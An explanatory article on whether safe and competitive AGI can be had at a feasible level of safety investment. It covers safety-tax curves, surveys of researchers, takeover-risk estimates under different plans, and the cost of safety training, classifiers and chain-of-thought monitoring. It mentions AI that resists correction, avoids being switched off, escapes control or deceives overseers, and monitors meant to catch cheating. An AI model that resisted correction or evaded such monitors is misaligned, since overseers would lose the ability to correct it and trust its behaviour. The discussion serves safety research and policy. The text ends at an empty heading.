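# Whether safe and competitive AGI can be had at a feasible level of safety investment

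## The disagreement and who is on each side

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Some writers define it more strictly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) uses the term for AI that is competitive with humans in every cognitive domain. In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark uses a definition from Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, under which AGI can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at human level or better. Several companies are trying to build such a system. Many people who study the risks think this could end in catastrophe, even human extinction, if the system pursues goals that its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it.

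Some people assume that developers can make AGI both safe and competitive if they spend enough on safety, so the danger is that they will spend too little. Others suspect that no amount anyone could be persuaded to spend would be enough, and that companies and states will at some point have to agree to slow, limit or stop development.

### What the claim means

Alignment means that an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend, and the word also refers to research toward that goal. Safety investment is the money, computing power and staff devoted to safety research and to safety measures such as testing and monitoring.

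Nobody can reduce the chance of catastrophe to zero, so "safe" here means that the chance is below some stated acceptable level. People differ widely over that level. *List of disagreements in AI safety*, a wiki page, has an entry on how strong a guarantee is needed, with positions ranging from mathematical proof to ordinary machine-learning practice. Two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree on whether it is safe if one would accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and the other only one in a million.

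A system is competitive if it roughly matches systems built without the safety effort in capability, cost and speed. This requirement rules out some designs that look fairly easy to make safe. *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas*, by the computer engineer Wei Dai, gives the example of an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. A human has to carry out whatever the oracle recommends, which is slow and expensive, so a company that relies on oracles falls behind one that lets its AI act directly. An AI that imitates a human is limited in capability instead, because it can be faster and cheaper than the person it copies but no smarter.

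The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the extra cost, delay or lost capability of a safe system compared with an unsafe one. A haulier whose lorries keep to the speed limit has a similar disadvantage, because its deliveries arrive later than those of a rival whose drivers speed. The haulier stays in business if the delay is small or if the police stop the rival.

Feasible investment is the investment in safety that developers or states could be induced to make, which depends on whether they act alone or under an agreement. A company acting alone can invest only as much as its lead over its rivals allows. It could invest much more under an agreement that also binds those rivals. The claim that no feasible investment would be enough therefore depends on both how hard the technical problem is and how far people can be induced to cooperate, and someone can reject it on either ground.

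The sufficiency view is that a feasible safety investment would make AGI both safe and competitive. People who hold it must think that enough work can solve alignment, and that developers would pay for that work or governments could make them pay. They can still think that alignment is hard and that companies behave badly. The insufficiency view is that perhaps no feasible investment would be enough, for instance because the missing research would take too long however well funded it was, or because unsafe designs will always outcompete safe ones.

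Developers and states have to coordinate on a minimum level of safety spending if the sufficiency view is right, so that nobody gains by spending less. If the insufficiency view is right, they have to coordinate on limiting capabilities, which at some point means holding back systems they could build.

People with fairly similar probabilities can still disagree, because much of the dispute is about how much to prepare for the less likely outcome. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that a feasible level of safety spending would make competitive AGI safe still sees a 30% chance of needing the other kind of agreement, which would probably take years to prepare.

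### Where the question comes from

Dai put the disagreement in roughly this form in 2019 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. He had started by asking who was working on global coordination for AI safety and where they were discussing it. He asked because many technical safety researchers no longer aimed at a complete solution. They were looking for partial solutions that would buy time for coordination, or that would help only if the world coordinated better.

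A source told Dai that a fair amount of discussion went on in private, some of it kept there for fear of spreading dangerous information. Dai then got access to a small sample of the documents, which he thought was at least somewhat representative. The writers all seemed to assume that a safe and competitive AGI could be had at some reasonable level of technical investment. They saw the main coordination problem as a race to the bottom, in which some developers underinvest in safety to get ahead. Technical researchers, as Dai read their current discussions, were instead saying that perhaps no feasible investment would produce such a system, and that the world would probably need to coordinate at a certain point to stop, limit or slow progress in AI or its use.

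If Dai read both groups correctly, each was relying on the other to do the hard part. Technical researchers were working on partial solutions, hoping someone would arrange the coordination these required. Governance researchers were planning for a milder kind of coordination because they expected that investment in safety could produce a full solution. Dai asked whether his impression was correct and, if so, how the two groups could close the gap.

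One participant replied that they had the same impression, at least of governance people who were not much involved in technical alignment, and made an exception for the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Another agreed and suggested convincing researchers at the main AI companies, institutes and funders that safe, competitive AI is not possible, then asking them to tell the governance researchers. Dai doubted it would be that simple. He knew of at least one person who had left a safety organisation partly because they had come to think the goal was too difficult. Another had told him privately that they had little idea how their research would contribute to a safe and competitive AI but, as far as he knew, had not published that view. He thought most safety researchers did not see producing evidence that the problem is hard as part of their job, and that if a few did speak up, governance researchers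 would probably dismiss them as outliers.

A further participant said that all this was strongly different from their own impressions, but that the two of them could not settle the matter without discussing particular people. The same participant then guessed at three sources of the disagreement:

- whether the kinds of transformative AI that are reasonably likely within 25 years can be aligned at all;
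- how plausible the extreme levels of cooperation are that Dai wanted;
- how much governance researchers' careers and credibility matter.

This participant, who claimed a position perhaps midway between Dai and the median governance researcher, put the probability of transformative general AI within 20 years at about 10%. They gave about 6% to getting an incorrigible one (a system that does not let people correct it), and about 5.4% to getting one that is both incorrigible and not competent enough at philosophy, a particular concern of Dai's. They gave about 5% to extreme cooperation, which they said was correlated with having general AI.

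The forecasts of when such AI would arrive date from 2019, but the ratios between the numbers are still informative. Six divided by ten is 60%, so the participant, who disputed Dai's picture, still thought that transformative AI would more likely than not resist correction if it came within those two decades. The two roughly agreed on how difficult the technical problem was but differed over what to do about it. The participant would have liked more people to work on extreme cooperation, but was content for a double-digit percentage of governance researchers to continue with less extreme and more likely measures, which would get people to listen to them.

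The exchange is weak evidence about the field, because nobody else could check the documents and only a handful of people answered. But the pattern does appear in public material. Dafoe, a governance researcher at Yale and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), included "corner-cutting" as a heading in a talk to machine-learning researchers. He illustrated it with Demis Hassabis's January 2017 remark about a "harmful race to the finish where corner-cutting starts happening and safety gets cut". Talk of cutting corners makes most sense if the system would have been safe without the cuts, so this way of describing the problem fits the sufficiency view. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and is highly technical, so in Dai's own period the assumption he ascribed to governance researchers already had a prominent source among the people building the systems.

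### What surveys of researchers show

A survey could test Dai's claim about professions. None of the well-known surveys includes his question, which would be something like "how likely is it that a feasible level of safety investment would make AGI both safe and competitive?", though some include similar questions.

Rob Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) is the survey closest to this question, and it has the advantage of letting respondents identify as technical safety researchers, governance or strategy researchers, or both. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers are among the most pessimistic about alignment. In May 2021 he sent the survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the funder Open Philanthropy,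 and 44 (about 38%) responded.

He asked them how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer to the first question was 20% and the mean was about 30%. For the second, the median was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

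Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would put more than 10% on a claim close to his question about research. Of the 19 respondents from those organisations who did technical or strategy work, 11 gave answers above 10%. Among the technical researchers alone it was 10 of 15, which leaves one of the four who did only strategy work. That difference is in the direction Dai's claim predicts, but four people are very few. Two strategy researchers at FHI also gave answers very close to 10% on both questions, so a change of a point or two could have altered the count.

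The bigger difficulty is that the research question is about an effort no budget could buy. Bensinger asked people to compare the actual future with one in which humanity makes a huge effort, and suggested they picture ten thousand of the best researchers working for 200 subjective years before AGI arrives, with nothing else about the world changed. Someone who answers 50% thinks such an effort would help a great deal, but may hold either view about an effort that a company or government would actually pay for.

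The gap between a respondent's two answers is more informative. Bensinger pointed out that someone might give a lower number for the research question if they expected serious risk from misaligned AI to remain even after the huge effort. One respondent, who answered 26% for too little research and 66% for unintended behaviour, gave three reasons for the difference, which summarise the insufficiency view: whoever builds the system may apply a solution badly or not at all; alignment may always reduce capability, so that competition leads to disaster; or alignment may be impossible. Another, who answered 20% and 90%, held that enough technical research was necessary but not sufficient.

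A respondent who answered 25% and 30% gave a more surprising reason for the small gap. They argued that a civilisation that paused everything for such a research project would have to be very willing to sacrifice the competitiveness of its AI systems, and that this willingness would let it remove most of the risk. On this reading, a person can give research a high score because the question also assumes a long pause.

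Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, covered a broader set of institutions than Bensinger and got a higher response rate. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 prominent safety and governance researchers, of whom 75 (56%) replied. Most of their questions assumed an existential catastrophe from AI and asked which of five scenarios had caused it, so the results do not show whether more spending would have averted it. They also asked for the overall probability of such a catastrophe and got a mean of 23% and a median of 10%. These figures are lower than Bensinger's, even though the question was not limited to a particular cause. This may be because their list included more governance institutes, but differences in the definitions and in who chose to reply could explain it equally well. Two surveys with different questions cannot establish that safety and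 governance researchers disagree.

FAR AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on 17 interviews with a varied group of safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked each expert to imagine that the safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and to say how. The answers centred on technical solutions, spreading a safety mindset among AI researchers, sensible regulation and building a basic science of AI. Most of this is compatible with the sufficiency view, and some participants counted the call for a pause among the community's mistakes.

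But Adam Gleave, a technical researcher, called it an open question whether "a reasonably careful AI company is enough to prevent a takeover" by AI. This is close to Dai's question, but about a single company. David Krueger, another technical researcher, saw the failure of global coordination as the fundamental problem. He compared it with climate change, where some forty or fifty years of scientific consensus have not produced effective joint action. These interviews are limited evidence of who disagrees, because nobody from MIRI was available and the interviewer reported only the views that people happened to raise. Silence on a topic therefore does not count as disagreement.

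Surveys of AI researchers in general reach many more people, but their questions bear less directly on this disagreement. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts ran its third poll of the field since 2016, and 2,778 of the about 20,000 researchers it invited took part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted. If others declined for the same reason, the respondents are more concerned than the field as a whole. Even with a representative sample, an estimate of the risk would not show whether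 more spending would remove it.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a survey of 111 AI experts to look for the causes of the disagreement. Of these experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The experts fell into two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an agent that may escape control. Field's examples of the extremes are two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

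### Researchers on the unexpected side

The views of individual researchers also make it hard to divide the sides by profession. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, leaned towards optimism in the same year that Dai wrote. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he argued that many algorithmic problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible, which inclined him to think that AI safety problems are reasonably likely to be easy. He put the chance that people could solve AI safety on paper in advance at one in three or better. He was far from certain, but much less doubtful than Dai said technical researchers were.

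A more recent example is the computer scientist Boaz Barak's blog post *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He expects safety to require many overlapping layers of defence and a great deal of work on safety infrastructure, before and after a system's release, rather than one brilliant insight. His position belongs with the sufficiency view because an organisation can hire people to do this work, although he does not claim that developers will pay for it.

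On the technical side, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, is at the opposite end. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, his standard for safety is only a significant chance that anybody survives, and he thinks even this is too difficult. He does not say it is impossible in principle, and estimates that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work robustly. But nobody has that textbook, and he thinks nobody will get it through the usual trial and correction in the time available. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark also raises a problem of timing, arguing that the world is closer to building AGI than to knowing how to align or control it.

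Not everyone in governance and strategy now shares the assumption that Dai found in his documents, and perhaps not everyone ever did. Aguirre (2025), who heads the Future of Life Institute, which works largely on policy, argues in *Keep the Future Human* for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence and building other things instead. Katja Grace, who works on forecasting and strategy at AI Impacts, challenges the common belief that people cannot coordinate to hold back dangerous AI in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026). She observes that some people who apparently give in to arms race pressures also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. An earlier AI Impacts essay, *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, uses "slowing down" to include any agreement to halt a category of work until there is strong confidence in its safety, and accepts that the halt might be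 permanent for an intrinsically unsafe system.

Beliefs about coordination may divide people at least as much as beliefs about alignment do. In a LessWrong discussion, *Global online debate on the governance of AI*, Christiano responded to the suggestion that views of the alignment problem determine about 90% of the variation in people's strategies. He wrote that in most groups, people who agree on how difficult alignment is still disagree a huge amount. More of the disagreement comes from their expectations about what different groups will agree to, how conflicts will go, and how an organisation nominally committed to safety will behave internally.

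That would explain much of the confusion about who believes what. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard, and international agreement even harder, may work only on safety research because it seems the least bad option, and an observer will assume they think a feasible level of safety investment is enough. Others may think that level is probably enough for alignment but still want a pause, because a pause looks achievable and the stakes are high. Dai's reasons go beyond alignment in the narrow sense. He writes that AGI increases the risk of totalitarianism, and that he supports a pause partly to allow more time to work out how the transition could go well in that respect.

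## How much safety a given investment buys

As AI systems become more capable, the amount of safety work they need changes, and so does the amount developers will pay for. A developer might make today's models safe for very little money and still be unable to afford the safety work for a much more capable system, so a single figure for the cost of safety would do little to settle the dispute. It is easier to think of the dispute as being about a curve that plots required safety effort against capability.

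### The safety tax as a function of capability

Owen Cotton-Barratt drew this curve in *Safety tax functions* (2024) to reconcile two ways of talking about AI safety. People who talk of solving the alignment problem imagine that spending on it can stop once somebody has the solution, while those who talk of paying a safety tax imagine that it continues forever at a steady rate. Cotton-Barratt treats both as special cases of a function that gives the safety level S needed to avert the danger at each capability level C of a dangerous technology.

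Neither capability nor safety has an obvious unit, so he measures each by the total work that goes into it, in dollars or researcher-months. The safety tax is the ratio of safety work to capability work, S/C. If $10 billion of capability work requires $1 billion of safety work, the tax is 10%. A tax of 100% means safety requires as much spending as capability, or half of the total. He admits the measure is a bit messy, because it mixes the cost of research with the cost of applying the results.

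Ordinary axes would misleadingly make the required tax look close to 100%, when it could be a thousandth of that or a thousand times as much. They could also squeeze a technology's early years into a corner of the graph, because investment may grow by several orders of magnitude over the technology's life. Cotton-Barratt therefore uses logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. Because log S = log C + log(S/C), every constant tax becomes a diagonal with the same slope, and a higher tax only moves the diagonal up. His final version puts the tax itself on the vertical axis, so a reader can draw a horizontal line at the tax they expect the world to pay and see whether the curve ever rises above it.

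He expects a typical curve to have a hump. A technology too weak to do much harm needs hardly any safety work. Once nothing important remains to be discovered, developers pay only to apply safety methods they already have. In between, they have to pay for the missing research as well. He lists four features of the curve that affect how hard it is to keep safety spending high enough, in what he guesses is their order of importance:

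- **The height of the peak** is the most that the tax ever comes to. A peak of 0.1% should be fairly easy to pay, while a peak of 1,000 times capability spending would take "very serious coordination".
- **Its suddenness** is how steeply the tax rises as capability grows.
- **Its duration** is how long the tax stays near the peak. People may accept a large expense more readily if it is close to a one-off.
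- **The long-run level** is what the tax settles at afterwards. It matters because competition eventually has time to put pressure on any cost that a developer could avoid.

A sudden rise in the required safety tax is harder to meet than it looks from the rate, because the new rate also applies to past capability work. Suppose a developer has spent 100 units on capability and 10 on safety. Its next model takes 10 more units of capability work, and at that level the required tax jumps from 10% to 25%. The developer now needs 27.5 units of safety work in total, which is 17.5 more than it has done. With the 10 units of capability work, its new spending comes to 27.5 units, and nearly two-thirds of that must go to safety.

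A single curve also covers only one acceptable level of risk. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate contour for each level. The contours lie close together when people understand the problem well and extra safety mostly means having backups. He suggests that they may be far apart for AI because people have little idea how hard the problem is. Whether the tax is affordable can then depend on how much risk is acceptable.

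### Where the peak may fall for AI

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, argues that the safety tax for AI probably peaks when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He thinks that systems about as good as humans at research and strategic planning have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build independent power or secretly run a leading AI laboratory, and a company looking for them could make it much harder for them to steer its work from inside.

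He expects the tax to have fallen again by the time of strong superintelligence, because less advanced systems will have worked out much of the general theory of alignment. He also thinks it must be possible to build a mind that does useful and safe thinking by construction, so it needs little oversight.

He worries about the period in between because AI may automate some fields of research long before others. Capability research may come first because gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in safety. Each dollar spent on capability would then produce much more progress than before, and the safety tax would rise. People would also understand the danger less well than they will later, making it harder to agree to pay the tax. He concedes that safety research could advance faster instead, and he is "not super confident" in the overall picture.

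Cotton-Barratt argues in part that good safety research needs philosophical competence, which he expects strongly superintelligent systems to have in some sense. Will Aldred, a commenter, gave only a 30 or 40% chance that a superintelligence would have enough of it by default to avoid an existential catastrophe, even if it was trying to do what people wanted. Cotton-Barratt replied that safety research needs only a weaker kind, the ability to reason well about questions that have empirical answers nobody can yet test. Developers could select for this ability by testing training methods on toy problems with known answers. If it does not carry over to real problems, the safety tax may stay high for much longer than Cotton-Barratt expects.

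### Four possible shapes

The two views of safety investment correspond to different assumptions about the curve. It could take four shapes:

- **A problem solved once.** Total safety work levels off after somebody finds a solution, so its share of spending falls towards zero as capability spending grows. Cotton-Barratt's examples are error-correcting codes and fire-resistant building materials, although even the codes carry a small running cost.
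- **A constant share for ever.** Safety work has to grow in proportion to capability work. Computer security may be like this, because new infrastructure keeps opening new ways to attack it.
- **A temporary peak.** The share rises while important research is missing and then falls to a lower level.
- **A requirement that rises without limit.** Each gain in capability calls for a more than proportional increase in safety work, until no developer can pay for it.

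The sufficiency view assumes that the required investment is affordable, whether it is a one-time expense, a constant share, or a temporary peak. The insufficiency view allows that the requirement may rise without limit, but it also holds if the requirement temporarily peaks above what anyone will spend, since a catastrophe at the peak would prevent people from reaching the period when safety requires less investment.

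In his essay *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano counts a method as a success if the fraction of resources that goes to alignment falls towards zero as systems become more powerful, which is the most favourable case. He grants that this may be impossible, but sees no fundamental obstruction yet. A method that stops working at higher capability needs continuing research, which he would accept if it took only modest resources. He warns that it is easy to be too optimistic about this in advance.

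In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, compared two of these possibilities for AI systems that do alignment research but are less efficient because of safety measures. If each generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work worth 1% of its development cost, a 1,000% tax on that work raises it to only 11%. But the costs compound if each generation also carries a higher tax than the last. If one discovery would solve the problem for good, humanity only needs to be able to raise more than its total cost before it is too late.

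Leike also thought that most of the cost of aligning an early OpenAI model would have been the same for a model ten times larger. This suggests that alignment's share of total cost falls as models grow, at least while the same techniques work. He expected those techniques to fail once models do tasks that humans struggle to evaluate, so a low alignment tax on present models is weak evidence about how high the tax will peak.

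### Paying the tax or reducing it

*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea of an alignment tax and Christiano with popularising the term. An encyclopedia entry on LessWrong describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With a maximum tax, alignment removes all of the system's performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. According to the entry, the truth is probably somewhere in between.

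Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to pay the tax and reducing it. The first can be done by persuading individual developers or, as EA Forum's *Alignment tax* adds, by helping groups coordinate so that they can all pay. The second can be done by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. On the graph, getting the tax paid raises the budget line, and reducing the tax lowers the curve.

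The two responses help each other, because a small cost is easier to agree on than a large one. The tax may also be small even if parts of a system are expensive to secure. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes that developers use very expensive safeguards only for actions that could be catastrophic. If one action in a thousand costs 100 times as much as usual, the total cost rises by about 10%. This works only if people can tell in advance which actions are dangerous, or can design the work to confine the danger to a few of them. The 10% also excludes the cost of research into safeguards that don't exist yet.

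### A budget against a requirement

The following example uses invented numbers. A developer has 100 units of resources for its next system. Acting alone, it can spend 10 on safety before a less careful rival overtakes it. If an agreement requires its rivals to match its safety spending, it can spend 30 before the participants would abandon the agreement.

| Safety requirement at the peak | Can the developer pay alone? | Can it pay if rivals must match it? | What follows |
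|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | Yes | Yes | No agreement needed |
| 25 units | No | Yes | An agreement on safety spending |
| 60 units | No | No | Wait until research lowers the requirement to 30 |
| More than 100 units | No | No, even with everything it has | Do not build the system |

At 8 units, an agreement is necessary unless every developer able to build the system can and does pay, because a rival that spends 3 units still endangers everybody. At 25 units, the main problem is the race to the bottom, because each developer would pay if it knew the others would too.

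If safety takes 60 units, the developer has enough resources, but neither it nor its rivals will give up that much. The developer can stop and let safety research catch up, but unless its rivals stop too, one of them will build the unsafe system first. The agreement between them therefore has to limit capabilities. A government that took the danger as seriously as a war might instead provide the 60 units, and the problem would again be one of spending.

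If safety required more than 100 units, even a developer that spent everything on it would not have enough. Later research might lower the requirement, so that the decision not to build only meant a long wait, but nobody could be sure of this at the time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* for having the option to slow down in case stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Developers that prepared only for a requirement of 25 units would lack that option if the requirement was 60.

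The budgets of 10 and 30 units depend on how well people coordinate. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) sets out plans for different levels of political will, each with a different amount of time for safety work. Plan A has strong international cooperation, ten years for safety work, and a slow, controlled transition. He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% with almost no dedicated effort. Plan D is roughly the present world, with about ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures. *The current bottleneck is political will* gives his estimate of the risk under Plan D as about 45%.

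These are tentative guesses, and even a 7% risk counts as safe only by a very lenient standard. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes an intermediate case, in which a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and will slow down for several months. These resources are still not enough for a high degree of safety, and a takeover is arguably the most likely outcome. An alignment solution that needs few extra resources might prevent a takeover because competitors would adopt it, but competitors who are racing hard would refuse one that needs many.

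### Money, time and new ideas

Much of the dispute is about what would reduce the investment needed for a given level of safety. Money can pay for more researchers and computing power, but some research has to happen in sequence, which takes time. A field may also lack an idea that neither more money nor more time is sure to produce. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses "safety progress" for whatever expands the range of systems a developer can build safely and reduces the investment needed to reach a given level of capability safely. Money, time and new ideas could each contribute to it.

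In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of MIRI uses a toy model to show that extra funding can speed up alignment research only so much. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years, so the whole job takes at least 25 years however many people a funder hires. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it completes all of the parallel work, because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year pieces.

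Soares's numbers are illustrative. He thinks many people can study the behaviour of existing models at once, whereas work that needs a new theoretical framework is more sequential and might have to wait for a new generation of researchers. One commenter objected that engineering often goes much faster in wartime, when many people work on it in parallel. Another replied that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem. A third thought that rough practical know-how might be enough to align the first capable systems, which could then help align their successors.

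The amount of time that money can save can also change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, which is about technology in general, argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the means to divide and coordinate it, such as software that lets a team of AI agents work on one project. Better tools would let more spending replace some of the waiting, though some steps would still have to be done in sequence.

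In the 60-unit case, it matters a lot whether money, time or a new idea is missing. If money would bring the requirement down to 30, developers could have avoided the wait by funding the research earlier, and the sufficiency view was right about the cause. If the research needs ten years of sequential work, an agreement to limit capabilities has to last about ten years. If it needs a new idea, nobody can predict how long the participants will have to wait.

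## What safety measures cost in performance and computing

The earliest measurements come from companies that were turning language models into helpful assistants. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, tested a very light measure, a prompt of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, which the model reads before each task. The prompt made small models noticeably worse at writing Python code but improved the two largest, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, tested a heavier measure, training the language model GPT-3 on people's rankings of its answers. The resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on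 two reading tests, a test of common sense, and translation from French to English. Mixing some of the original training text back in reduced all these losses. InstructGPT then did better than GPT-3 on common sense but still did worse on reading and translation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes much the same pattern in later work, in which the available remedies leave a slight loss.

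### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer, have shown much larger losses. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained s1.1-32B, an openly available reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of safe replies to harmful questions. They did this once with the DirectRefusal dataset, in which a short, fixed thought precedes each refusal, and once with SafeChain, in which the reasoning is long. They then measured the model's accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

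| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost completely safe by this measure, but the model lost more ability than it had gained from reasoning training. With SafeChain, it kept most of its ability but still answered nearly a third of the prompts harmfully, so the smaller loss came with much less safety. The averages are rough because one of the three tests, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, and a single answer moves its score by more than three points. Each round of safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors.

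Two other models of the same size gave quite different results. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 lost only one point with SafeChain, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO32B lost eight points with the same data and became no safer.

Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model had lost so little because a closely related model had written the SafeChain examples. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed this up with a smaller model, s1.1-7B, which rewrote the safety examples in its own words before being trained on them. Before any safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples reduced this to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten ones reduced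 it only to 48.7%. The share of safe responses was 96.3% with the rewritten examples, compared with 99.5% with the originals. With two other datasets, rewriting left the model's reasoning average at 44.1% and 42.3%. The method recovered about three-quarters of the loss in the best case and a fifth in the worst, leaving the model 9 to 16 points below its original average.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim to eliminate the tax. They define it as max(0, J₀ − J₁), where J₀ and J₁ are a model's average scores on harmless reasoning tasks before and after safety training, so the tax is zero if the score improves. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, their method computes one direction that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the safety step points partly against the reasoning direction, the method subtracts the opposing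 part.

Suppose that moving to the right improves reasoning, and that the best step for safety goes 3 units left and 4 units up. The method keeps only the 4 units up. This avoids harming reasoning but shortens the safety step from 5 units to 4, so safety improves less. Sun and colleagues try to limit this reduction by choosing reasoning examples that conflict with safety as little as possible. They report no loss of general reasoning in models with between 1.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. However, their mathematical argument shows only that the method removes the main part of the loss at each step, so small losses could still add up over a long training run. The method can also protect only the abilities that the chosen reasoning examples exercise.

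Other training methods also seem to do little harm to performance. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports that, after safety training, four models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters scored 9 to 14 points higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, some scores rose and none fell by more than 3.7 points.

Huang and colleagues had concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. The later results make this doubtful, at least for training that teaches a model to refuse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, also advises measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. But reasoning scores capture only part of what a model can lose. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) defines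 the loss more broadly, as the loss of useful answers to harmless questions. It compares each model with an unaligned version in the same language, because otherwise a model that was always weak in that language would appear to have lost much of its usefulness through alignment.

### Filters and readable reasoning

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and check its inputs and outputs. Anthropic does this with classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations for things like help with making chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing to be practical. The improved version raised computing use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

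Nearly a quarter more computing is a serious disadvantage for a company that competes on price. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company reduced the increase to about 1%. Anthropic first replaced the separate checks on requests and answers with a classifier that reads both together, which worked better but increased computing by 50%. It then added a probe, which needs much less computing because it looks for signs of harmful content in internal computations the model has to carry out anyway. Only exchanges that the probe flags go on to the classifier, so a false alarm from the probe uses a little more computing, but the user still gets an answer.

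*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on the same system at the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that the system uses a fortieth of the computing needed to run the more demanding classifier on everything. In a month of real use, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Anthropic also says that it protects better than its predecessor. These are the company's own measurements, but if they are right, about a year of research cut the computing needed to roughly a twentieth without any loss of safety. A measure's initial safety tax can therefore be a poor guide to its eventual one.

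A model's written reasoning may reveal that it is cheating or deceiving its users, but only if the reasoning contains enough information about what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well an observer can predict such behaviour, and calls what must be given up to improve it a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained a family of models, the largest with about a hundred times as much initial training computation as the smallest, and had each reason at various lengths. It then compared models that did equally well on tests of mathematics, science and coding.

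OpenAI found that a small model that reasoned for longer could match a large one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. However, the small model needed more computing per answer. With that much computing, the large model could also have reasoned for longer and been slightly more capable than the small one. OpenAI describes this loss of capability as small and thinks developers may have to accept it to deploy later models safely. But it trained each model only once and did not count the extra time users would wait for an answer.

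The performance lost to safety measures may also differ a lot between models. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports only a weak and variable relationship between capability and monitorability in two small models. In one, the versions that were better at mathematics were also easier to monitor in that subject, but in the other they were harder to monitor. One highly monitorable version performed substantially worse on the tasks.

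### Restricted release

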